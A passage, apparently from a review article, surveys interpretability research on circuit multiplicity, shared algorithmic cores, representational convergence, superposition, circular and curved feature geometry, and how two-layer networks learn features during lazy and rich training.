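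Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. Their main task was again indirect object identification, in which the model must pick the right one of two names. They searched for a small set of connections that does the task when all the others are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two searches returned 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, with only 96 in common. Both circuits scored the right name higher than the other every time.

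Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But the 11 connections look like a small core, because 20 random sets the size of these circuits would almost certainly share nothing, and the model picked the right name over 90% of the time using only those 11. The better argument against a core is that no single part seems indispensable. Three of the 11 connections reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves, yet deleting any one of the three from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more. When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they also found good circuits that avoid all three.

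They attribute the variety to all components adding to the same residual stream, which makes the model's preference for one name over another roughly a sum of many contributions. The 32,500 connections have so many possible subsets that some with little in common will have nearly the same sum, and a circuit passes the test as long as it favours the right name.

If so, fewer different circuits should pass a harder test, and one of their experiments supports this. It used another search method and required circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The two least similar circuits shared 34% of the connections found in either one, compared with 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name.

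### Whether different circuits work differently

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also compute differently. In their task, a Pythia model has to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D and later A B C, it should output D. They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, then extracted circuits for each band and for a mixed control. With five models and three repetitions, this gave 75 circuits.

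The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by largely the same mechanism, although the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections specific to one band also helped on the others. Exchanging activations between bands pointed to a shared mechanism as well.

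A negative result like this is informative only if the test can detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages below about one to three percentage points, depending on the model.

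They also warn about a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses. This method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit can seem complete largely because of connections that aren't part of it.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found, in contrast, that different methods of analysis can produce different circuits for the task with the two names in GPT-2. This matters for auditing, where two competent analysts should get compatible results. Mahale kept the model and the task fixed and varied the analyst's choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the damage. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The behaviour was mainly in early layers in about 48% of the circuits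 and mainly in late layers in 44%. Among circuits of equal size, two analyses disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

To find out whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked which sentences each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, barely more than expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against the idea that circuit searches return different versions of the same mechanism.

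This evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest ones were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, so they had no shared method for doing the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so any two of them agreed on most sentences, and kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same sentences.

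The two studies also differ in what they varied. Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed, changed the inputs and tested whether each circuit worked on the others' inputs. Mahale changed the method, which strongly affects whether the resulting circuit works. Both could be right, because circuits that do the task may share a mechanism while the analyst's settings determine which connections represent it. To settle this, someone would have to run Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from Mahale's study.

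Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from when the model is asked only who the main character is. Across the three models, this made the intermediate step the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

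Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had only a small lead, but in 4 of the 13 where the lead was large. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, which would explain the pattern. Suppose four neurons reduce the lead by 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the lead is 4, either of two separate pairs can overturn it, because a 3 and a 2 make 5. If the lead is 6, two separate groups can't both overturn it, because together they would need more than 12 and all four neurons total only 10. As with the circuits in GPT-2, the number of rival explanations depends partly on how hard the test is.

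### Looking for what all solutions share

If many circuits are equally good, one response is to look for properties that they all have. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes a method for this called Algorithmic Core Extraction. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. The method has five steps:

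1. Record the layer's activations on many inputs and subtract their average. This gives a matrix H with one row per input.
2. For each input, compute how fast the task's outputs change with each activation. Stack these slopes in a matrix J.
3. Multiply H by the transpose of J and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank the strongest patterns in a matrix. The top patterns, translated back into activations, give directions that vary a lot and also affect the output. They span the core.
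4. Keep only the part of the activations that lies in the core, and check that performance survives. Then remove that part and check that performance falls to about chance.
5. Examine the activations inside the core, for example by fitting a linear rule for how they change from one step to the next.

If a and b vary independently over the same range, the late adder's core is the direction (1, 1). Projecting (3, 4) onto it gives (3.5, 3.5), which still sums to 7 because the removed part, (−0.5, 0.5), sums to 0. The early adder's core is the direction (2, 1). Projecting (7, 4) onto it gives (7.2, 3.6), so the output is 7.2 instead of 7. This small error shows that the method depends slightly on how a network encodes its variables, but positions along the two cores still have a correlation of 0.98.

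Some properties don't depend on the encoding. If a linear rule A describes how the activations change, rewriting the activations with an invertible matrix G turns the rule into GAG⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues describe how quickly patterns grow, shrink or rotate under the rule. Schiffman suggests that explanations should rest on invariants like these.

The first test used a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Schiffman trained three small transformers, from different random starts, to predict the next of four states. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, though their weights had almost nothing in common. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores lay at angles of 75° to 90° to one another, about the same as randomly chosen subspaces would. After the best linear map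 from one core to another, their activations had correlations near 0.99. The rule fitted inside each core also had nearly the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every such chain has.

However, much of this agreement may be unavoidable. To predict the next state, a network needs only the current one. If the core records just that, it contains only four different activation vectors. Four points span at most three dimensions once we subtract their average, and a linear map can turn almost any four such points into any other four. The correlations would then be close to 1 for any two networks that distinguish the states. The eigenvalues would match too, because the vectors follow one another with the chain's transition probabilities. So the experiment gives good evidence that each network's predictions pass through a small space that records the current state,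 but weaker evidence that the network has encoded the chain's dynamics.

The same method finds rotations in networks trained on modular (clock-face) addition. Schiffman also applied it to six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. One task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, and in each model a single direction in a late layer was enough to do this. With only that direction left, the models favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one in at least 91% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Removing the direction cut this to 25% or less, and reversing it to 10% or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

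Steering alone would be poor evidence that a direction is special. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different directions have the same effect on behaviour, unless one adds assumptions such as sparsity or consistency across layers. The removal test strengthens Schiffman's case. Prompts' positions along this direction also correlated between model families, at 0.62 to 0.94. Some correlation is inevitable when all the models know the grammar, but the correlation stayed positive after Schiffman corrected for whether the nouns were singular or plural.

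In the task with the two names, a core at the last word of the sentence could control the answer, but removing it hurt performance only a little. Schiffman had to combine it with another core at the repeated name, and removing both brought performance down towards chance. Together the two cores used 16 to 143 dimensions. A linear rule predicted how changes at the repeated name would affect the last word. A rule from the same model explained 77% of the change on average, and one from another model explained 60%.

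These results are compatible with the many circuits in GPT-2, because different sets of connections can write to the same few directions. But a shared core doesn't show that the models use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva's comparison suggested that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task in different ways, and none of Schiffman's six models is a Pythia model. Schiffman also acknowledges that demonstrating necessity, sufficiency and control doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

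### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about shared structure, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks' whole representations converge on a common statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Simon and colleagues cite common representations across models as one sign that a theory of deep learning is possible. Such convergence would need an explanation, because networks can produce identical outputs from different representations even on a single task.

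*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that width and depth both inflate the evidence that networks' representations converge as they get larger. With a fixed number of examples, wider networks score higher on many similarity measures even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and with more pairs, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

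To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This shows how high the best score can get by chance. The corrected score is

(observed score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

or zero if that is negative. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images.

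The effect of the correction depended on the measure. Centred kernel alignment compares two models using the similarities between all pairs of examples. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, so the trend weakened but did not disappear. Another measure counts how many of each example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close together but not on the distances between them.

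You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas the other measure is global and uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the examples into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links two models share. After the same correction, this agreement also rose with model capability. The trend flattened when they also required the shared links to match in length, and a similar requirement for nearest neighbours had the same effect. On this evidence, models converge on which examples are related, both locally and across the whole set, while the distances vary much more.

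This kind of agreement only loosely constrains which algorithm a network uses. Two networks might both represent 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 similarly because the sums are equal, even if one adds the numbers and the other looks up a stored answer.

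## How networks encode features in their activations

In the simplest encoding, each feature has its own neuron (a single unit in a layer), and the neuron's activation shows how strongly the feature is present. We could then read a layer by labelling its neurons one at a time. Some neurons in image classifiers work this way, such as those that respond to curves. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated properties.

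This code would also limit a layer to as many features as it has neurons. Nothing distinguishes individual neurons in a transformer's residual stream. As with the early and late adders, we could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the weights that read them, without changing the outputs. Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up with neurons only where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, though features often don't line up with neurons even there.

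### Directions that add

The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and it combines three claims:

- Each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, which need not lie along an axis.
- The strength of the feature is a length along that direction.
- When several features are present, their contributions add.

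As a formula, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each f is its strength. Only the encoding has to be linear. A feature such as "this text is in French" can be a complicated function of the input.

The best-known evidence that networks encode features linearly comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Another reason to expect linear codes is that a neuron's weighted sum can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step, whereas other codes may take several layers to read.

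People often use "linear representation" for several separate claims without distinguishing them. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counts at least three meanings of the term in the literature. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the claim that people can interpret the features as a further assumption, since a network could add up directions that correspond to nothing we have a word for. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) keeps the claim that features add but rejects the claim that each one needs only a single direction.

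### Three features in two dimensions

Bau Lab notes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that, in practice, the directions that seem to represent independent features aren't at right angles. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, which means encoding more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If the directions were all at right angles, a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions.

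The smallest symmetrical example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, 0.87), w₃ = (−½, −0.87)

To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction (multiply matching coordinates and add the results). A ReLU then removes some of the noise from the readouts by replacing negative values with zero.

| Active features | Activations | Readouts | After the ReLU |
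|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers the right pair, but each at half strength. When all three are active, their contributions cancel and the output is zero.

So the scheme helps only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p²(1 + p). The alternative, giving two features a dimension each and always guessing p for the third, has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below one third, and at p = 0.05 its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's.

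Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to store five features, of varying importance, in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

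An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A standard argument using random directions shows that the space can hold at least e^(nε²/4) unit vectors with no two having a dot product larger than ε. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the formula gives about 28,000 directions when ε is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when ε is 0.2.

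However, small overlaps add up. If 100 features with random directions are active at once in 4,096 dimensions, they disturb the readout of any other feature by about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. With 1,000 active features, the disturbance is about 0.49, roughly as large as in the triangle. A layer can therefore store a huge number of features only if few are active at a time.

### Computing with features in superposition

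The triangle stores three features in two dimensions, but we needed three ReLUs to remove interference from the readouts. It therefore saves a dimension but no neurons. Computing in superposition is harder because a layer has to compute more functions than it has neurons.

Hänni and colleagues described in 2024 how each neuron can help compute many functions of the form "inputs i and j are both on" at once. Each neuron is connected to a small random subset of the inputs. It outputs the number of those inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. When exactly two inputs are on, only the neurons connected to both fire. To check whether inputs 5 and 9 are both on, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If they are the two that are on, the average is 1. If 5 and 12 are on instead, a neuron in this group fires only if it is also connected to 12. Because the subsets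 are small, few neurons in the group are connected to 12, so the average stays near zero.

Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network needs on the order of √(m log m) neurons to compute m such functions, and they gave a construction that comes close to this minimum. The network needs this many because its weights have to record which pairs to compute. Listing m pairs takes about m log m bits, and n neurons have only about n² weights. Storing m features takes only about log m dimensions, so doubling the number of stored features adds a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number of computed functions multiplies the neurons needed by about 1.4.

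These results show what a network's weights can compute, but not whether training produces such weights. Elhage and colleagues did train small networks that computed absolute values in superposition. Another toy network seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that it wasn't computing in superposition. It outperformed a network that handles half of the inputs and ignores the rest, but this advantage came from noise that mixed the inputs into the training targets, and it disappeared without the noise.

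### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues argue that some features need several directions, whereas superposition, as described so far, gives each feature only one. They define a group of dimensions as a single feature if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are therefore not a single feature if they vary independently, but position on a circle is, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

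Researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that span more than one direction by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. They found circles on which the days of the week and the months appear in calendar order. The angle around the circle represents the day, rather than the length along a single direction.

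To find out whether models use their circular representations of days and months, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the representation of Monday to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so the presence of a circle alone is poor evidence that a model can calculate with it.

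Even when a model uses the circle, it may do the arithmetic elsewhere. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 treats "six months after August" as 6 + 8, gets 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. The sum was available after layer 18, but the answer's position on a circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the experiment on Mistral if the model reads the starting month from the circle but doesn't use the circle to add.

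There is only weak evidence that the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but found them small. In Llama 3.1, clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount.

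They then asked the model what time a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the representation along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They had also found a direction outside the circle by comparing late times with early ones. Moving the representation equally far in that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle rather than along it.

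Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle representing days of the week consists of seven separate states. Even when a sentence gave two days equal weight, the representation stayed near one of them, though it moved 21–27% closer to the centre. They also found that a small shift in the representation changes the model's later activations little near a day but much more between days. This result is harder to interpret because low sensitivity may not mark the states a model normally uses. Days are also discrete, so a quantity with many possible values would be a better test of whether networks use a continuous code.

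### A curve that counts characters

One quantity that a network can encode in its activations is the length of a line of text. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the line width and checks whether the next word will fit.

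Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Replacing only the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count, even though the averages do not lie along a single direction.

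A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby character counts similar and distant counts distinct. Along a single direction, 41 and 42 characters would be hard to tell apart, while giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. The bends also help the model compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so the dot product between the two is large when the count is, say, a few characters short of the width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left on the line.

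The same code can also be described as a set of features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with two or three active at a time. Interpolating between these features closely reproduces the curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in open models. The two descriptions make almost the same predictions, so choosing between them is partly a matter of convenience.

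### Deriving the shapes from the data

If such shapes came from the way people write, it should be possible to predict them without training a network. We can try this with the four seasons. Suppose that a table of how strongly words go together gives each season a score of 3 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season. We want a vector for each season such that the dot products match the table. Subtracting the average score of 2 leaves 1, 0 and −1. These are exactly the dot products of four points spaced evenly around a circle:

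winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

Each score in the table depends only on how far apart two seasons are, and the circle follows from that without our putting it in.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. These models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, compared with what chance would predict. If this relative frequency depends only on the distance in time or space between the things two words refer to, the words' coordinates along each of the strongest directions in the embeddings form a wave. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The two slowest waves form a circle for months, which repeat, and an open curve for historical years, which don't. Faster waves add ripples to the curve. The theory predicts the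 shapes well for embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and the internal representations of language models match them too.

In the strongest test, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics that should produce the circle, which was all the information about which months occur near which other months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle (leaving out "May", which has another meaning). The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", so the arrangement of the months can still be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary.

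These proofs don't cover language models, which also use context. For instance, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

Correlations also change what superposition looks like. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after squeezing it through a smaller layer. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Overlap between features often helped the reconstruction, whereas in the triangle it is an error to remove. For example, the autoencoder used "December" as evidence for "Christmas". In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better than when the word appeared alone. The features for the months again formed a circle.

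Whether a network exploits overlap between features or filters it out depends on how many dimensions it has. With 12 features correlated in a cycle, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the errors. Those with twelve gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours using the correlations, because in the ideal case the sum of squared weights grows with the number of dimensions instead of the number of features.

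Correlations in the training data can't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, because the task requires coordinates, and a linear probe could use that map to locate cities it hadn't been fitted on. Networks trained on modular addition learn circles for a similar reason, since they need sines and cosines to compute the sum.

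### Four working assumptions

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to test the assumptions of linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality. Ideally, the theory would derive each assumption from training and data, and so show when that assumption fails.

Linear representability is the best-supported assumption about how networks encode features. The evidence ranges from word arithmetic to the single direction that controls the choice between singular and plural verbs. Some recurrent networks are a clear exception, because they store a symbol's position in the size of the activation vector. Linear representability is also the assumption closest to having a derivation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under their symmetry condition, a linear readout from the r strongest directions recovers a one-dimensional quantity with a squared error that shrinks roughly as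 1/r. They confirmed this rate by recovering calendar years from embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The result also shows that a linear probe can work well even when a quantity's values don't lie along a straight line in the representation, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

The locality assumption is that features and circuits belong to particular parts of a network. In Llama 3.1, Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many attention heads each contribute a piece of the character-counting curve, because no single head produces enough variation to build all of it. We can already partly derive how concentrated a computation should be in the residual stream. If we rotate a network's starting weights consistently, plain gradient descent produces a rotated copy of the same trained network.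 Random starting weights usually favour no direction, so across many runs no single coordinate can be special. Adam, a common training method, breaks this symmetry because it scales the step for each weight separately. We still need to derive how concentrated a computation becomes where neurons have their own nonlinear functions.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs. The success of sparse autoencoders in finding interpretable directions is indirect evidence that features are sparse. The character count is harder to classify because every piece of text has a position in its line, so the count is always active when described as a curve, though fairly sparse when described as ten features. A derivation would predict from the data which features share dimensions. The one-third threshold for the triangle does this for a small case,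 but it assumes that features are independent. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues could recover the 522 most frequent words without a nonlinear step, while 4,073 others needed one. They do not have a complete mathematical account of where the boundary between the two groups falls.

Compositionality is the assumption that networks build complex computations from simpler parts. Llama 3.1 uses the same addition neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Even when it gave the wrong month, copying its activations into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum in 63% of trials, which suggests that it had added correctly but failed at converting the sum into a month. But the model can't freely recombine the parts it has. It can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, although converting 14 into February seems to need the same operation.

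Adding feature vectors also doesn't preserve which features belong together. The sum of "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" is the same whether the square is red or blue, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats how networks represent such structured data as an open question. A derivation of compositionality would have to show when training favours one shared mechanism over several separate ones. Weight decay is a plausible cause of sharing, because duplicate mechanisms need more weights, but it wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 shares its mechanism for addition across tasks but not its mechanism for conversion to a remainder.

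## Which features training builds first

The statistics of the data can favour one encoding over another, but training still has to build that encoding from random weights. We can follow this process exactly in two-layer linear networks like the early and late adders. They learn differently from a single matrix because the slope of the loss for each layer's weights depends on the other layer's weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how such networks learn from small initial weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

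### Strong patterns first

The solution starts from a table of how strongly each input correlates with each output in the training data. Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength s.

Suppose a network has one input per species and one output per property. If 16 animals can move and have no other listed property, and one plant has petals and no other listed property, the table of species and their properties has two modes. Movement has a strength of √16 = 4 and petals have a strength of √1 = 1.

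Let a be the size of a mode's weights in the first layer and b their size in the second. The network's own version of the mode has size u = ab, which should reach s. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(s − u), and b in proportion to a(s − u). If a and b start out equal, then

τ × du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. While u is tiny, it grows slowly because its growth is proportional to its size. It then speeds up, and slows again as the error s − u runs out. The result is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at about

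t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting size. With u₀ = 0.001, movement is half learned at 1.04τ and petals at 3.45τ. When movement reaches 90% of its final size, petals have reached only about 1%. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait for each mode without slowing its rise, so learning looks even more like a series of steps.

Depth causes the steps in learning. A network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero, learns every mode along a curve of the same shape, s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so each mode is half learned at t = 0.69τ.

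The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the starting weights already line up with the modes. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the curves were still a good approximation when the starting weights were small and random. The curves also roughly fitted a nonlinear network trained on the same task, though how well they fit probably depends on the task.

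*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to categories of living things. In an example adapted from the paper, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each species has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The times again assume u₀ = 0.001.

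| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The hidden activations separate in the same order. The canary and the salmon have almost identical activations until the mode that distinguishes them grows.

This order produces temporary errors. The network's score for "salmon can fly" should be 0, but it climbs to about 0.38 before it falls back. The first two modes push the score up because the salmon resembles the canary, and the third corrects it. A single-layer network never makes such errors. Saxe and colleagues compare them to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as the belief that worms have bones.

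The solution also determines the hidden representation up to a rotation, which Braun and colleagues' analysis did not. When training starts from very small weights, gradient descent reaches a network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. For addition, the hidden layer of this network keeps only a + b.

### Lazy and rich training

Larger starting weights can give a very different result. For a single mode of strength 1, if a and b both start at about 0.03, each grows roughly thirtyfold. If a instead starts at 10 and b at 0, a ends at about 10.0005 and b at about 0.1, because training never changes a² − b². The output is equally accurate, but the first layer has hardly changed.

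Researchers call training lazy when the loss falls but the features barely move, and rich when features form. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training more exactly. The network behaves throughout as if its output were a linear function of its weights, with the slopes it had at the start. For a squared loss, this is guaranteed when

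κ = (initial error × curvature of the output) / (slope of the output)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope and curvature describe how the output depends on the weights. In our example, κ is about 500 for the small start and 0.01 for the start at 10.

Multiplying a model's output by a large constant also makes κ small, as long as the initial output stays near zero. Chizat and colleagues therefore argue that lazy training comes from scaling, and that having many parameters isn't enough to cause it.

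Hidden units have to change more during training when the network's output is scaled down. If we add up the contributions of n hidden units and divide by √n, each unit has to change by only about 1/√n to correct the output, which is almost nothing in a very wide network. If we divide by n instead, each unit has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. Simon and colleagues show the effect of scaling in a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the units' weights gathered around the three correct directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved even though the loss fell.

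Lazy networks can fit their training data, but they often do worse on new inputs. Chizat and colleagues found that image classifiers lost accuracy as they became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks to compute whether exactly one of two conditions holds, leaving one region of inputs out of the training data. Only the rich networks gave the right answers in that region. The lazy networks had spread the inputs in random, nearly perpendicular directions.

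This makes lazy training a poor explanation of how networks first acquire features. It may describe later adjustments better, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy. If so, fine-tuning would mostly reuse existing features.

The relative scale of the layers' initial weights also affects how a network learns. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training dynamics of two-layer linear networks across different relative scales. Modes grow along S-shaped curves when the scales match, but all approach their targets exponentially at the same rate when the scales differ greatly. In the latter case, the layer with large weights stays almost independent of the task, but the layer with small weights still takes on the task's structure.

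To see whether the networks could use this structure, Dominé and colleagues trained them on a hierarchy of living things and then taught them a new property of one species. The networks extended the property to related species if the two layers had started at the same scale or the second had started larger, but not if the first had started larger. So a network can be lazy overall and still contain useful features in the layer with small weights.

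Training can also start lazy and become rich. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses networks that give each input its own pair of weights. If the weights start at a large scale α and are penalised with strength λ, the networks first behave like a fixed linear model, then at around time t = 2 ln(α)/λ move to a sparse solution that works on new data. This is one form of grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that random errors in the training labels can also push a network out of lazy training.

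### From plateau to plateau

A table of correlations no longer determines what a nonlinear network will learn. But if the weights start small, the loss often still falls in steps. The usual explanation involves saddle points, where every slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Setting all the weights to zero gives one such point. A network that starts nearby stays there for a long time, escapes, and then slows down again near another saddle with a lower loss.

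Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into a procedure for two-layer networks. At any time, some hidden neurons are active, while the rest are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output much. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the residual, which is the correct output minus the output of the active neurons.
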